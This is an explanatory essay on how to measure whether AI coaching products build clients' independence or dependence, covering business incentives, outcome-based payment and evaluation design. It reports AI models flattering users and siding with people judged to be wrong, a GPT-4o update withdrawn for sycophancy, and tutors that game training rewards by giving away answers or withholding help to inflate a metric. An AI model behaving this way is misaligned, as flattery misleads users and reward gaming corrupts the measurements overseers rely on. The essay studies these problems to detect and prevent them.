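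The company could have compared unaided scores. If the two versions differed by 12 points, as coaches A and B do, it would need about 44 clients per version to detect the difference, compared with about 770 per version for the difference in return visits. But the log records return visits automatically, while an unaided score takes months of coaching and then a four-week test that clients have to agree to take. A company that starts a new experiment every week will probably judge nearly all of them on return visits. Reminders and streaks are likely to do well, since their purpose is to bring people back, even if clients lose the habits when they stop using the app.

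Client approval can also shape the model, because developers commonly train it to produce replies that people rate highly. People rate a reply within seconds, long before anyone can tell whether the client has learned to plan. On a busy evening, the half-marathon client might give a thumbs-up to a finished schedule and a thumbs-down to a question about her notes.

### Flattery and the wish to return

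Users can give high approval ratings for flattery as well as for finished plans. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). The 11 models in this study, mentioned earlier, took the writer's side in 51% of a set of Reddit disputes in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

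The three experiments on people had 2,405 American participants. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined being in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behavior. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight turns with either a sycophantic or a nonsycophantic chatbot, assigned at random.

| Effect of the sycophantic replies | Change in average rating |
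|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | 9 to 15% higher |
| Willingness to use the AI again | 13% higher |
| Conviction of being in the right | 25 to 62% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 10 to 28% lower |

The 13% is a rise in the average answer on a seven-point scale, not in the number of people who would come back. The average rose by about 0.6 points after the live chats and 0.8 after the imagined disputes. The experiments didn't check whether participants actually returned or whether flattery left anyone less able to manage alone, so the "dependence" in the paper's title refers mainly to trust and stated intentions.

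The experiments also had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from people disliking criticism. Cheng, Lee and colleagues left it out because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Similarly, a client whose AI coach responds neutrally to an unrealistic plan may think the coach approves of it. Whether people like flattery or dislike criticism, a business loses if honest criticism makes clients less willing to return. Even a small effect would be valuable. If flattery cut monthly departures from 5% to 4.5%, a client's value would rise from $300 to $333.

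Making a coach sound less friendly probably wouldn't reduce its influence on clients' judgments. In one experiment, a warm, human-like tone did not significantly change how much a reply influenced people's judgments. In another, people rated a reply lower when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. Participants often described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair".

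### How a company can mislead without a false number

A company under pressure to show good results can do so using only true claims. Every claim in this table is true of coach B, whose clients do worse on their own than people who never had a coach.

| Claim about coach B | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| "Our clients go from 50 to 85" | The 85 is their score with the coach, and alone they still score 50 |
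| "Our graduates score 71 on their own" | Only 70 of the 1,000 clients graduated |
| "After six months, 30% are still active" | Those 300 clients average 49 unaided |
| "Clients lose no ability over six months" | Similar people without the coach rose to 55 |

A company can also test clients the day after coaching ends, while they still follow the coach's last plan, or end the study while the product is still new to them. Potel and Kumashiro describe a study of language learning in which students were enthusiastic about an AI chatbot at first, but after they used it, their interest fell quickly compared with their interest in a human partner. A survey in the first week would have recorded the enthusiasm but not the decline.

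The company also chooses which results to publish. Suppose it runs ten small trials of a coach that has no effect on independence. The chance that at least one of them shows a statistically significant benefit is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. Readers who see only that trial can't know about the other nine. If the company publicly registers each trial before it starts, readers can at least ask about the unpublished ones.

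Outsiders can measure the independence gain without the company's data, because they can buy the product. The three-group trial described earlier needs about 128 people who never get coach A, 128 who lose it after three months and 20 who keep it for six. The 504 months of subscriptions would cost about $10,000 at $20 a month. Recruiting and testing the participants would cost much more, but a large employer or a research group could afford it. The company might change the coach during the trial, and the result would then apply to a version that is no longer available.

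Only the company can contact all the clients who left, or compare thousands of clients who had different versions of the coach. An agreement to share such data is most useful if both sides sign it before anyone knows the results, because a company that can withdraw later will be most tempted to do so when the results are bad.

### When independence is good business

The subscription model exaggerates the conflict for most apps, because clients leave much faster than 5% a month. In the review of app studies described earlier, a median of about 70% had stopped within 100 days, or roughly 30% a month. At that rate, a client is worth $50. If graduation adds 3 percentage points to the monthly rate, a client's value falls to about $45, and each client has to bring in only 0.1 others on average to make up the loss.

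The company could also recover the money by reducing other departures from 30% to 27% a month. It might do this with a coach that helps discouraged beginners through the first few weeks, which would benefit them too. For many clients the problem is too little coaching. In one year-long study that Potel and Kumashiro describe, students mostly didn't explore what a writing-feedback chatbot could do, and some asked for a human coach. A third of the leaders assigned to a chatbot in the trial by de Haan and colleagues never opened it. But a company should still count clients like these separately from graduates, or its efforts to help them will also keep graduates from leaving.

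Graduates may also return with new goals. When 8% of clients leave each month and 3 of those 8 points are graduations, three-eighths of all departures are graduates. If a share *s* of them come back for another stay like the first, a client's value becomes

*$187.50 ÷ (1 − 0.375s)*

If half the graduates return, the value is about $231, and the number of recruits needed falls from 0.6 to 0.3. Even if every graduate returned, the value would only get back to $300. Returning clients can reduce the company's loss from graduation, but they can't make graduation profitable unless they stay longer or pay more the second time.

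The remaining possibility is recommendations, but it is unclear whether building independence earns more of them. A runner who finishes her first half marathon will probably recommend her coach whether or not she could plan the next race alone, and her friends will see her medal but not her unaided score. If each client of the coach that builds reliance brings in an average of 0.2 others, each client of the coach that builds independence must bring in 0.92 for the two coaches to earn the same, because 187.50 × 1.92 equals 300 × 1.2.

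Employers can change the incentive by buying a fixed number of sessions. A coaching company paid for eight sessions per employee gains nothing by making a ninth necessary, and it saves money if someone needs only five. It could also save money by coaching badly, so the employer needs evidence of results. If the employer bases renewal on how many employees used the coach, the coaching company again has a reason to maximize use.

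Reputation does restrain companies when a fault is easy to see. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it had made the model too flattering. An AI coach that gradually takes over its clients' planning is unlikely to cause a similar scandal. Clients do well while they use it, and those who struggle after canceling may well blame themselves or subscribe again.

### Paying for results instead of months

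Some buyers pay for outcomes. The largest current experiment is ACCESS, a ten-year test by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs Medicare. It began on July 5, 2026, and pays organizations to manage chronic conditions using technology. Mondaq's *CMS Expands The ACCESS Model* reports that the services include health coaching and that 160 organizations take part. Mondaq's *CMS Expands ACCESS Model To Cover More Chronic Conditions* reports that insurers covering another 165 million Americans have pledged to adopt similar payments.

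Under CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets*, an organization treating depression or anxiety can receive up to $180 per patient for the first 12 months, including any share the patient pays. CMS pays Medicare's part in monthly installments until it has paid half, then withholds the rest until the year is over. The organization earns the full amount if at least 50% of its patients meet all their required targets, such as a minimum improvement in symptoms. CMS can also cut the payment if too many patients start treatment for the same condition with another provider.

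The ACCESS rules deal well with one of the distortions above, because patients who leave or disappear still count in the total and a missing final measurement counts as a failure. Suppose 40 of 100 patients leave and 35 of the remaining 60 meet their targets. A company might report a success rate of 58%, but under the rules it is 35%, well short of the threshold.

Payment doesn't depend on whether results last after the service ends. An organization can submit a patient's final depression score up to 180 days before the end of the year, and if she gets worse afterward, the early success still counts. It can bill only for months in which it provides active care. Here is the most it could receive for a patient who meets her target in month seven:

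| What happens next | Most the organization can receive |
|---|---|
| She leaves after month seven and stays well | $105 |
| She stays enrolled until month 12 | $180 |
| She stays enrolled for a second year | $270 in total |

The organization loses $75 in the first year when she leaves, at the same $15 a month as in the subscription example. CMS could remove this penalty by paying the $75 if she still met the target at month 12 without having used the service since month seven.

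The rules do reward organizations when patients taper their use, though. Active care can consist of periodic check-ins, as long as the organization also reports the required measurements, and the monthly rate is the same whether a patient needs help every day or hardly at all. A patient who manages mostly alone therefore costs less to look after, which gives the organization a reason to teach her, provided she stays enrolled. The lower rate for a second year strengthens this incentive.

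None of the targets measures how well patients do without help. If a patient lowers her blood pressure by 15 points because an app tells her what to do every morning, the organization is paid as if she had learned to do it herself. The targets also compare each patient with her own starting point, so people who would have improved anyway count as successes. A control group could reveal this, and CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions* says the agency may randomly assign a small share of applicants to one. If CMS followed both groups after care ended, it could find out how much of the benefit lasts, but the control group is for evaluating the whole program and doesn't affect what each organization earns.

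CMS designed ACCESS to reduce spending while preserving or improving the quality of care, and many people with chronic conditions will need support for life, so it would be unfair to call the program a failure for any of this. Chronic muscle and joint pain was originally the exception, because ACCESS would pay for only one 12-month period. In September 2026 CMS announced that it would extend that support for certain conditions, saying that managing chronic pain is an ongoing need. It is also adding a program for quitting smoking in spring 2027, which would be a good place to pay for lasting results because the aim is for people to stay off cigarettes after the help stops.

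### What AI developers say they aim for

Anthropic and OpenAI, which develop general assistants, have made public commitments that most small coaching companies haven't had to make. Anthropic's constitution for Claude accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version on October 29, 2026, organized around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which is close to what an independence gain measures.

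The new Spec also criticizes models that optimize for "immediate approval", in a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. The model should consider how a person might respond with more information or more time to think, but it shouldn't treat its guess as the person's decision. If the half-marathon client has said she wants to learn to plan but then demands a finished schedule, this seems to mean the model should remind her of that goal and then let her choose. A client who chooses the schedule every week would still come to rely on the coach.

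OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes a commitment to aim for benefit to users, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. That leaves OpenAI to decide which time is beneficial. A client who spends ten minutes a week having her plan written for her values that help, so OpenAI could easily count those minutes as a benefit.

These commitments may not carry over to coaches that other companies build on OpenAI's models. The support for human agency consists of defaults, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version, lets developers override many defaults. Thezvi reads the order of authority as essentially unchanged, so a coaching company could probably tell the model to write every plan. OpenAI justified this freedom in 2025 by saying it trusted that developers who impose overly restrictive rules will be less competitive. In coaching,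 competition could work against independence, because clients may find a coach restrictive if it requires them to show their own draft.

OpenAI acknowledged in October 2026 that its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, and the 2025 version contained a similar admission. Outsiders can partly check whether a model follows the published rules by sending it test requests and comparing its replies with them. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests models this way, reports that significant gaps remain between developers' promises and their models' behavior. It gives the flattering GPT-4o update as an example, since the Spec then in force prohibited sycophancy.

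Tests of what a model writes can't show how much weight client ratings had in its training, or which measure the company used to decide whether to release a new feature. An employer choosing an AI coach can ask the company for its last ten product experiments and the measure it used to decide each one. If that measure was return visits in all ten, the company has been selecting for use, whatever its published principles are, and the employer should insist on an unaided test before signing a long contract.

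## Combining the measures into a verdict and guarding against gaming

A developer who changes an AI coach every month can't wait half a year for unaided scores after each change, and an employer with a contract to sign may not be able to either. Both have to act on faster measures and find out later whether those were accurate. The slower measures also tend to cost more.

| Measure | First useful result | Main cost | Decision it can support |
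|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation records | Days | Coding, and checking the grader | Fixing a coach that writes every plan |
| Usage data and questionnaires | Weeks | Reaching clients who left | Finding out why clients stay or leave |
| Transfer test | Three to four months | Supervised sessions and blinded raters | Choosing between two randomly assigned versions |
| Randomized trial with follow-up | Five months or more | Recruiting and keeping a control group | Releasing the coach |

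Developers can use a bad result sooner than a good one. If a coach writes every plan in 200 conversations without asking for the client's own, the developer can fix that the same week. Conversations that look fine only justify moving on to the next test.

### Checking a fast signal against a slow one

Statisticians call a fast measure that stands in for a slow one a surrogate. Cancer researchers, for example, use tumor size as a surrogate for survival. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several surrogates into one prediction of the long-term outcome. In the simplest version, past data show how much each signal adds to the prediction, and an experiment shows how much the new treatment moves each signal:

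*predicted effect = sum of (effect on each signal × long-term points per unit of that signal)*

Suppose a coaching company has early signals and six-month unaided scores for 300 past clients, including some who stopped using the coach. Each extra percentage point in a client's share of the planning in week two is associated with a six-month score 0.15 points higher. Each extra point on a one-hour unaided planning task in week four is associated with a six-month score 0.4 points higher. In a randomized comparison with the old version, a new version of the coach raises the planning share by 20 percentage points and the task score by 3 points. The predicted improvement in the six-month score is (20 × 0.15) + (3 × 0.4) = 4.2 points.

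The prediction is right on average if three assumptions hold. The groups in the experiment must be comparable, which random assignment takes care of. The new version must affect the six-month score only through the measured signals. And those signals must relate to the six-month score in the same way for new clients as for past ones.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment at four sites in California. They hid the long-term results at one site and predicted them from the other three. Using six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare, they came close to the real effect over nine years. But early and later employment are the same kind of measure, while a client's share of a conversation is a different kind of measure from her unaided score.

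*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms, who agreed that an early reading of the long-term measure itself is often hard to improve on. The paper cites an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. For a coach, the closest equivalent is a short unaided test, so the one-hour task in week four probably deserves more trust than anything in the conversation log.

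The company should also check how much a signal adds to what it already knew. Suppose starting scores explain 36% of the variation in six-month scores, and adding the week-two share raises this to 42%. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the typical error in predicting one client's score falls only from 16 points to about 15. That improvement is too small to justify telling a client that she is becoming dependent.

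### When a good predictor misleads

A signal that predicts the outcome well among past clients can still move in the opposite direction from the outcome when the coach changes. In this invented example, half the clients are diligent. They do more of the planning and score higher later, but doing more of the planning isn't what raises their scores. The new version of the coach refuses to write plans.

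| | Old version: share of planning | Old version: later unaided score | New version: share of planning | New version: later unaided score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diligent clients | 60% | 65 | 80% | 62 |
| Other clients | 30% | 50 | 50% | 47 |

Under the old version, clients whose share is 30 percentage points higher score 15 points higher on average. The new version raises everyone's share by 20 percentage points, so the formula predicts that scores will rise by 10 points. Instead they fall by 3, because clients no longer see a good plan or hear the reasons for it.

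This is the surrogate paradox. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule it out. Higher values of the signal must go with better outcomes, the treatment must not lower the signal, and treated people must do no worse than untreated people with the same signal. The example breaks the third condition. A client with a 50% share scores 47 with the new version but would score 60 under the old pattern. The company can only discover this by measuring six-month scores under the new version, so it needs at least a few slow trials no matter how good its fast signals look.

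Most participants in the workshop thought it was rare for an effect to change direction over time. Changes to content quality were among the exceptions. When Facebook removed some quality rules from its ranking for a random group of users, they were more active after a month but less active after two years. Asking a client for her own draft is a similar change, since it takes more of her time now for a benefit later, so a coaching company shouldn't take much comfort from the 95%.

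Sigerson and colleagues also warn that a surrogate can stop working once a company acts on it. If activity on day 7 has predicted activity on day 60, a team can raise day-7 activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but day-7 activity may then no longer predict day-60 activity. They found that surrogates work well only for experiments of the same kind as those they were learned from. A formula learned from changes to a coach's questions may therefore fail for a change to its reminders.

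A model update can also make the formula inaccurate, even if nobody at the coaching company intended a change. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend that providers rerun the same evaluations after every major update. A coaching team can send the new model a fixed set of client requests on the first day, then compare new clients' week-two signals with those of earlier clients. Existing clients' signals are harder to interpret at first. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that people learn to avoid tasks a model does badly, so an improvement may not show until they try those tasks again. When the new clients reach six months, the team can check whether the formula still predicts their scores.

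### Rules written before the results

With seven or eight measures, a company can nearly always find one that supports the decision it wanted. It should therefore write down, before the trial, what result would lead to which decision. One workable set of rules uses the 95% range for the independence gain and treats a loss of more than 3 points as unacceptable:

1. *Release* the coach if the whole range lies above −3.
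2. *Change* the coach if it fails the first rule and the whole range lies below zero.
3. *Collect more data* in any other case, in a new trial of a size fixed in advance.

The company may advertise that the coach builds independence only if the whole range lies above zero. The choice of 3 points is a judgment about how much ability clients would give up for the help they get, so it would be sensible to ask some clients first.

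The first rule stops a company from passing by running a trial too small to detect an effect. Suppose adjusting for starting scores reduces the standard deviation from 20 points to 16. If the coach has no effect on independence, the trial then needs about 450 people per group for an 80% chance of release. If the coach has a true gain of 7 points, the trial needs only about 40 per group. The rule therefore gives a company that can't afford a large trial a good reason to build a coach that teaches clients to manage on their own.

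### Two coaches and one scorecard

Suppose a company tests two new coaches, C and D, under these rules. For each coach, 150 clients use it for three months and then lose access, and 40 others keep it. Another 150 people never have a coach. A month after the withdrawal, everyone starts the transfer test.

| Measure | Coach C (95% range) | Coach D (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in client's share of planning, months 1 to 3 | +4 points (−1 to +9) | +30 points (+25 to +35) |
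| Fall in weekly sessions, months 1 to 3 | 10% (2 to 18) | 55% (48 to 62) |
| Clients who say they feel dependent | 14% (8 to 20) | 6% (2 to 10) |
| Score with the coach | 79 (74 to 84) | 65 (60 to 70) |
| Unaided score | 61 (58 to 64) | 55 (52 to 58) |
| Assistance gap | 18 (12 to 24) | 10 (4 to 16) |
| Independence gain (controls score 56) | +5 (+1.4 to +8.6) | −1 (−4.6 to +2.6) |

When working alone, coach C's clients manage a new goal better than coach D's clients do. But coach D looks much better by month three, because its clients do more of their own planning, need fewer sessions and rarely feel dependent.

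The conversations show why. From the third week, coach D answers almost every request with another question. Its clients write their own plans because they have no choice, and blinded raters give those plans an average of 11 points out of 25, the same as in month one. Many clients then stop asking. Coach C's clients keep their weekly session but bring harder problems to it, so their share of the work hardly grows.

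Coach C passes the first rule, so the company releases it and may also advertise the gain. Coach D's range includes losses larger than 3 points, which rules out release, but it also includes gains, so the company collects more data. In a second trial with 400 people per group, the change is −3.2 points (−5.4 to −1.0). The whole range is now below zero, so the company has to change the coach.

A weighted total of all seven rows could easily have put coach D first. The faster measures are more useful for working out what to fix. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) contrasts three AI tutors: one that answers and makes the decision itself, one that asks questions and never gives the answer, and one that gives more help when the learner stalls and less once she makes progress. Coach D behaves like the second. Its developer could try the adaptive design next,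 though it would need its own trial.

### Results for clients with lasting needs

An average can hide people for whom independence is the wrong goal. Suppose that in each of the two main groups for coach C, 30 of the 150 people have lasting trouble with planning, for example because of ADHD.

| Coach C | Independence gain (95% range) |
|---|---|
| Clients with lasting planning difficulties | +1 (−7 to +9) |
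| Everyone else | +6 (+2 to +10) |

The trial had only 30 people on each side, so it can't rule out a substantial loss for the first group. But these clients score 74 with the coach and 42 without it, so it helps them a great deal. The company should let them keep it, leave them out of any target for falling use, and recruit more of them for the next trial. It should also report how many stay above a safe minimum when the coach is unavailable.

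The company should name such groups before the trial and keep the list short. If it looks at enough groups afterward, chance alone will probably make one seem harmed or helped.

### What goes wrong when a measure becomes a target

The developer might have produced Coach D's figures by training the coach to raise the client's share of the work. Any measure can become similarly misleading once a company rewards it, so each one needs to be checked against a second measure that the same tactic would not improve.

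| Target | How it goes wrong | Check to pair with it |
|---|---|---|
| Client's share of the work | The coach refuses help and clients write poor plans | Blinded marks for a sample of plans |
| Falling use | The coach becomes tiresome and clients leave | Unaided scores of those who left |
| Small assistance gap | The coach gives worse help | Score with the coach |
| Transfer test score | The coach drills the test | New tasks the developer hasn't seen |
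| Improvement since the start | The company recruits people who were improving anyway | A randomly assigned control group |
| Low felt dependence | The coach keeps telling clients how independent they are | What clients did alone last week |

A company can get impressive figures without changing the coach, for example by signing up people who have just begun a time-management course.

Withholding help can backfire even when the developer means well. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites evidence that withholding help can demotivate less skilled learners and make them more dependent, and that people may get around the limits if they can use an unrestricted assistant. Its own experiment rewarded people for relying less on AI help, but found no evidence that the reward changed how often they asked for answers or how well they later performed without AI.

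Keeping one measure out of training and product tuning also helps, and the transfer test in the final trial is the best candidate. If the measures used in training improve while the reserved test doesn't, the coach has probably learned to raise its scores without helping clients.

### Training assistants on what people can do later

Researchers have begun to train AI systems on outcomes closer to independence. Their first attempts with tutors used results they could measure almost immediately. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) rewarded messages that were likely to make the student's next reply correct. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) rewarded the student's solution after the conversation and used another model to detect tutors that gave away the answer.

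In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) used something close to a transfer test. After a conversation with a tutor about one mathematics problem, a simulated student tried a similar new problem. The student could see only what it had written itself, not the tutor's messages, so the tutor could no longer earn a reward just by stating the answer.

The smallest tutor still gave away the solution in 61% of conversations when no separate rules penalized false statements and giving away the solution, and in 31% when they did. The student's improvement was nearly the same in both cases, 0.23 and 0.25 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Giving the answer away no longer raised the tutor's reward, but it didn't lower it either, so training on that reward didn't discourage the habit. A good test score therefore doesn't prove that a coach taught well, and developers still need to read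 the conversations.

Training also removed a valuable behavior from the largest tutor. It asked students to justify their reasoning more than twice as often as before, but it stopped asking them to work independently. Each training conversation covered a single problem, and letting students work alone tends to help only over several. A coach trained on single sessions could fail in the same way, so its reward would have to cover months and more than one goal. The students were also copies of one fixed language model, which can't forget a lesson over time or lose interest.

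Two experiments on physical skills used human participants. In *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) built a system that shares the controls of a simulated racing drone with a learner. They based its reward on how well the learner would fly without the coach, and trained it on simulated learners. In a study with 33 people, 40 minutes of practice with this system cut lap times by an average of 27.9%, compared with 11.3% and 6.2% for two other coaching methods.

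Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, did something similar for simulated racing and parallel parking, with 60 people. Their system steers learners toward situations in which they would do much better with help than without it, treating a large assistance gap as a sign of where practice is most useful. Gains in unassisted skill were up to seven times those from standard shared control, and learners had half as many collisions as people practicing alone. Both systems could detect within seconds whether a learner had crashed. In coaching, it may take weeks to find out whether a client's plan was any good, so the method won't carry over easily.

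For advice, developers can at least delay the rating. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one shopping assistant on ratings given right after the conversation and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome. They tested both with 200 people, who rated the assistant twice on a five-point scale.

| Trained on | Rating at once | Rating after learning the outcome | Regret rate |
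|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so they didn't reveal the difference in regret. A coaching company could ask the half-marathon client to rate her plan after she has followed it for three weeks. This would penalize bad plans, but it wouldn't favor a coach that teaches planning, because Coach B's clients would probably be delighted with their plans in hindsight too.

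In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to fill in predictable text and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. In an 18-person study, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time. The study also measured how much of the suggested code they kept, but not whether they could program better alone. A coach built this way might fill in the dates on a training plan and leave the client to decide what to give up in a busy week.

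Large developers have also moved in this direction. After withdrawing an overly flattering update to GPT-4o, OpenAI said it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness. ThePrint reports that Anthropic studied conversations in which people asked Claude for guidance and used the findings in training Opus 4.7. Anthropic's published analysis measured flattery, which a grader can find in a conversation, but a loss of planning ability appears only later and outside the conversation.

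Anderson and colleagues sensibly suggest that companies first use follow-ups, days or weeks later and only with consent, to evaluate their models, and train on the answers only after showing that they reflect what matters. Critics might object that this invites surveillance and lets a company decide what is good for people. Anderson and colleagues reply that it should be an optional mode with public aims and advice that people can override. For a coach, that would mean letting the client choose between learning to plan and having the plan written for her, and judging the coach against that choice.

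### A minimum protocol for a small team

A team of three or four people can get a useful answer in about five months, plus recruitment time.

1. Write down the release rules, the largest acceptable loss and any subgroups, and register them publicly.
2. Try the coach with 20 clients for two weeks, code their conversations by hand and fix whatever is plainly wrong. Then leave the coach unchanged until the trial ends.
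3. Recruit 150 people, give them all an unaided test, and randomly assign half to the coach and half to no coach.
4. Withdraw the coach after three months, on a date clients have known from the start, with exceptions for anyone who needs it to stay safe.
5. A month later, give everyone the four-week transfer test, including clients who quit in the first week. Pay people to finish it, and have blinded raters mark it.
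6. Report the independence gain with its range, the number of missing scores and the results for each subgroup. Then apply the rules.
7. After every model update, rerun a fixed set of client requests and code 100 new conversations. Repeat the trial if the results shift by more than an amount chosen in advance.

If 60 people in each group finish, the range will extend about 5.7 points either way. With a limit of −3, coach A would then pass about 93% of the time and coach B less than 1%. A coach with no effect would pass about 18% of the time and otherwise nearly always need more data. A trial of this size is good at separating helpful coaches from harmful ones, but it usually can't show that a coach with no effect is harmless. These figures assume that the missing scores don't favor either group.

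A team that can't run even this much can build a small test into the product. *LearnAdapt Praxis* (2026) describes a workplace learning system that restricts help once a learner begins an independent attempt at a new task. Without a control group, such a test can't measure an independence gain, but it would show the team which steps its clients still can't do alone.

### Questions for a buyer to ask a vendor

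1. *How do your clients score on a new goal without the coach, compared with people randomly assigned to have no coach?* The answer should include a range. A vendor with no answer may still have a useful product, but it has no good evidence about independence.
2. *How many people started the trial, and how many took the final test?* Ask for both groups separately.
3. *What help could each group still use during the test?* If clients still had the coach, the result includes assistance.
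4. *Who wrote and marked the test?* The people who trained the coach shouldn't have seen the tasks.
5. *Which measures did you use to train or tune the coach?* Give less weight to good results on those.
6. *What has changed since the trial?* If the vendor has replaced the underlying model, ask what it rechecked.
7. *How did clients with lasting needs do, and can they keep the coach if our contract ends?* An employer should settle this before offering the coach to anyone who may come to need it to get through the working week.
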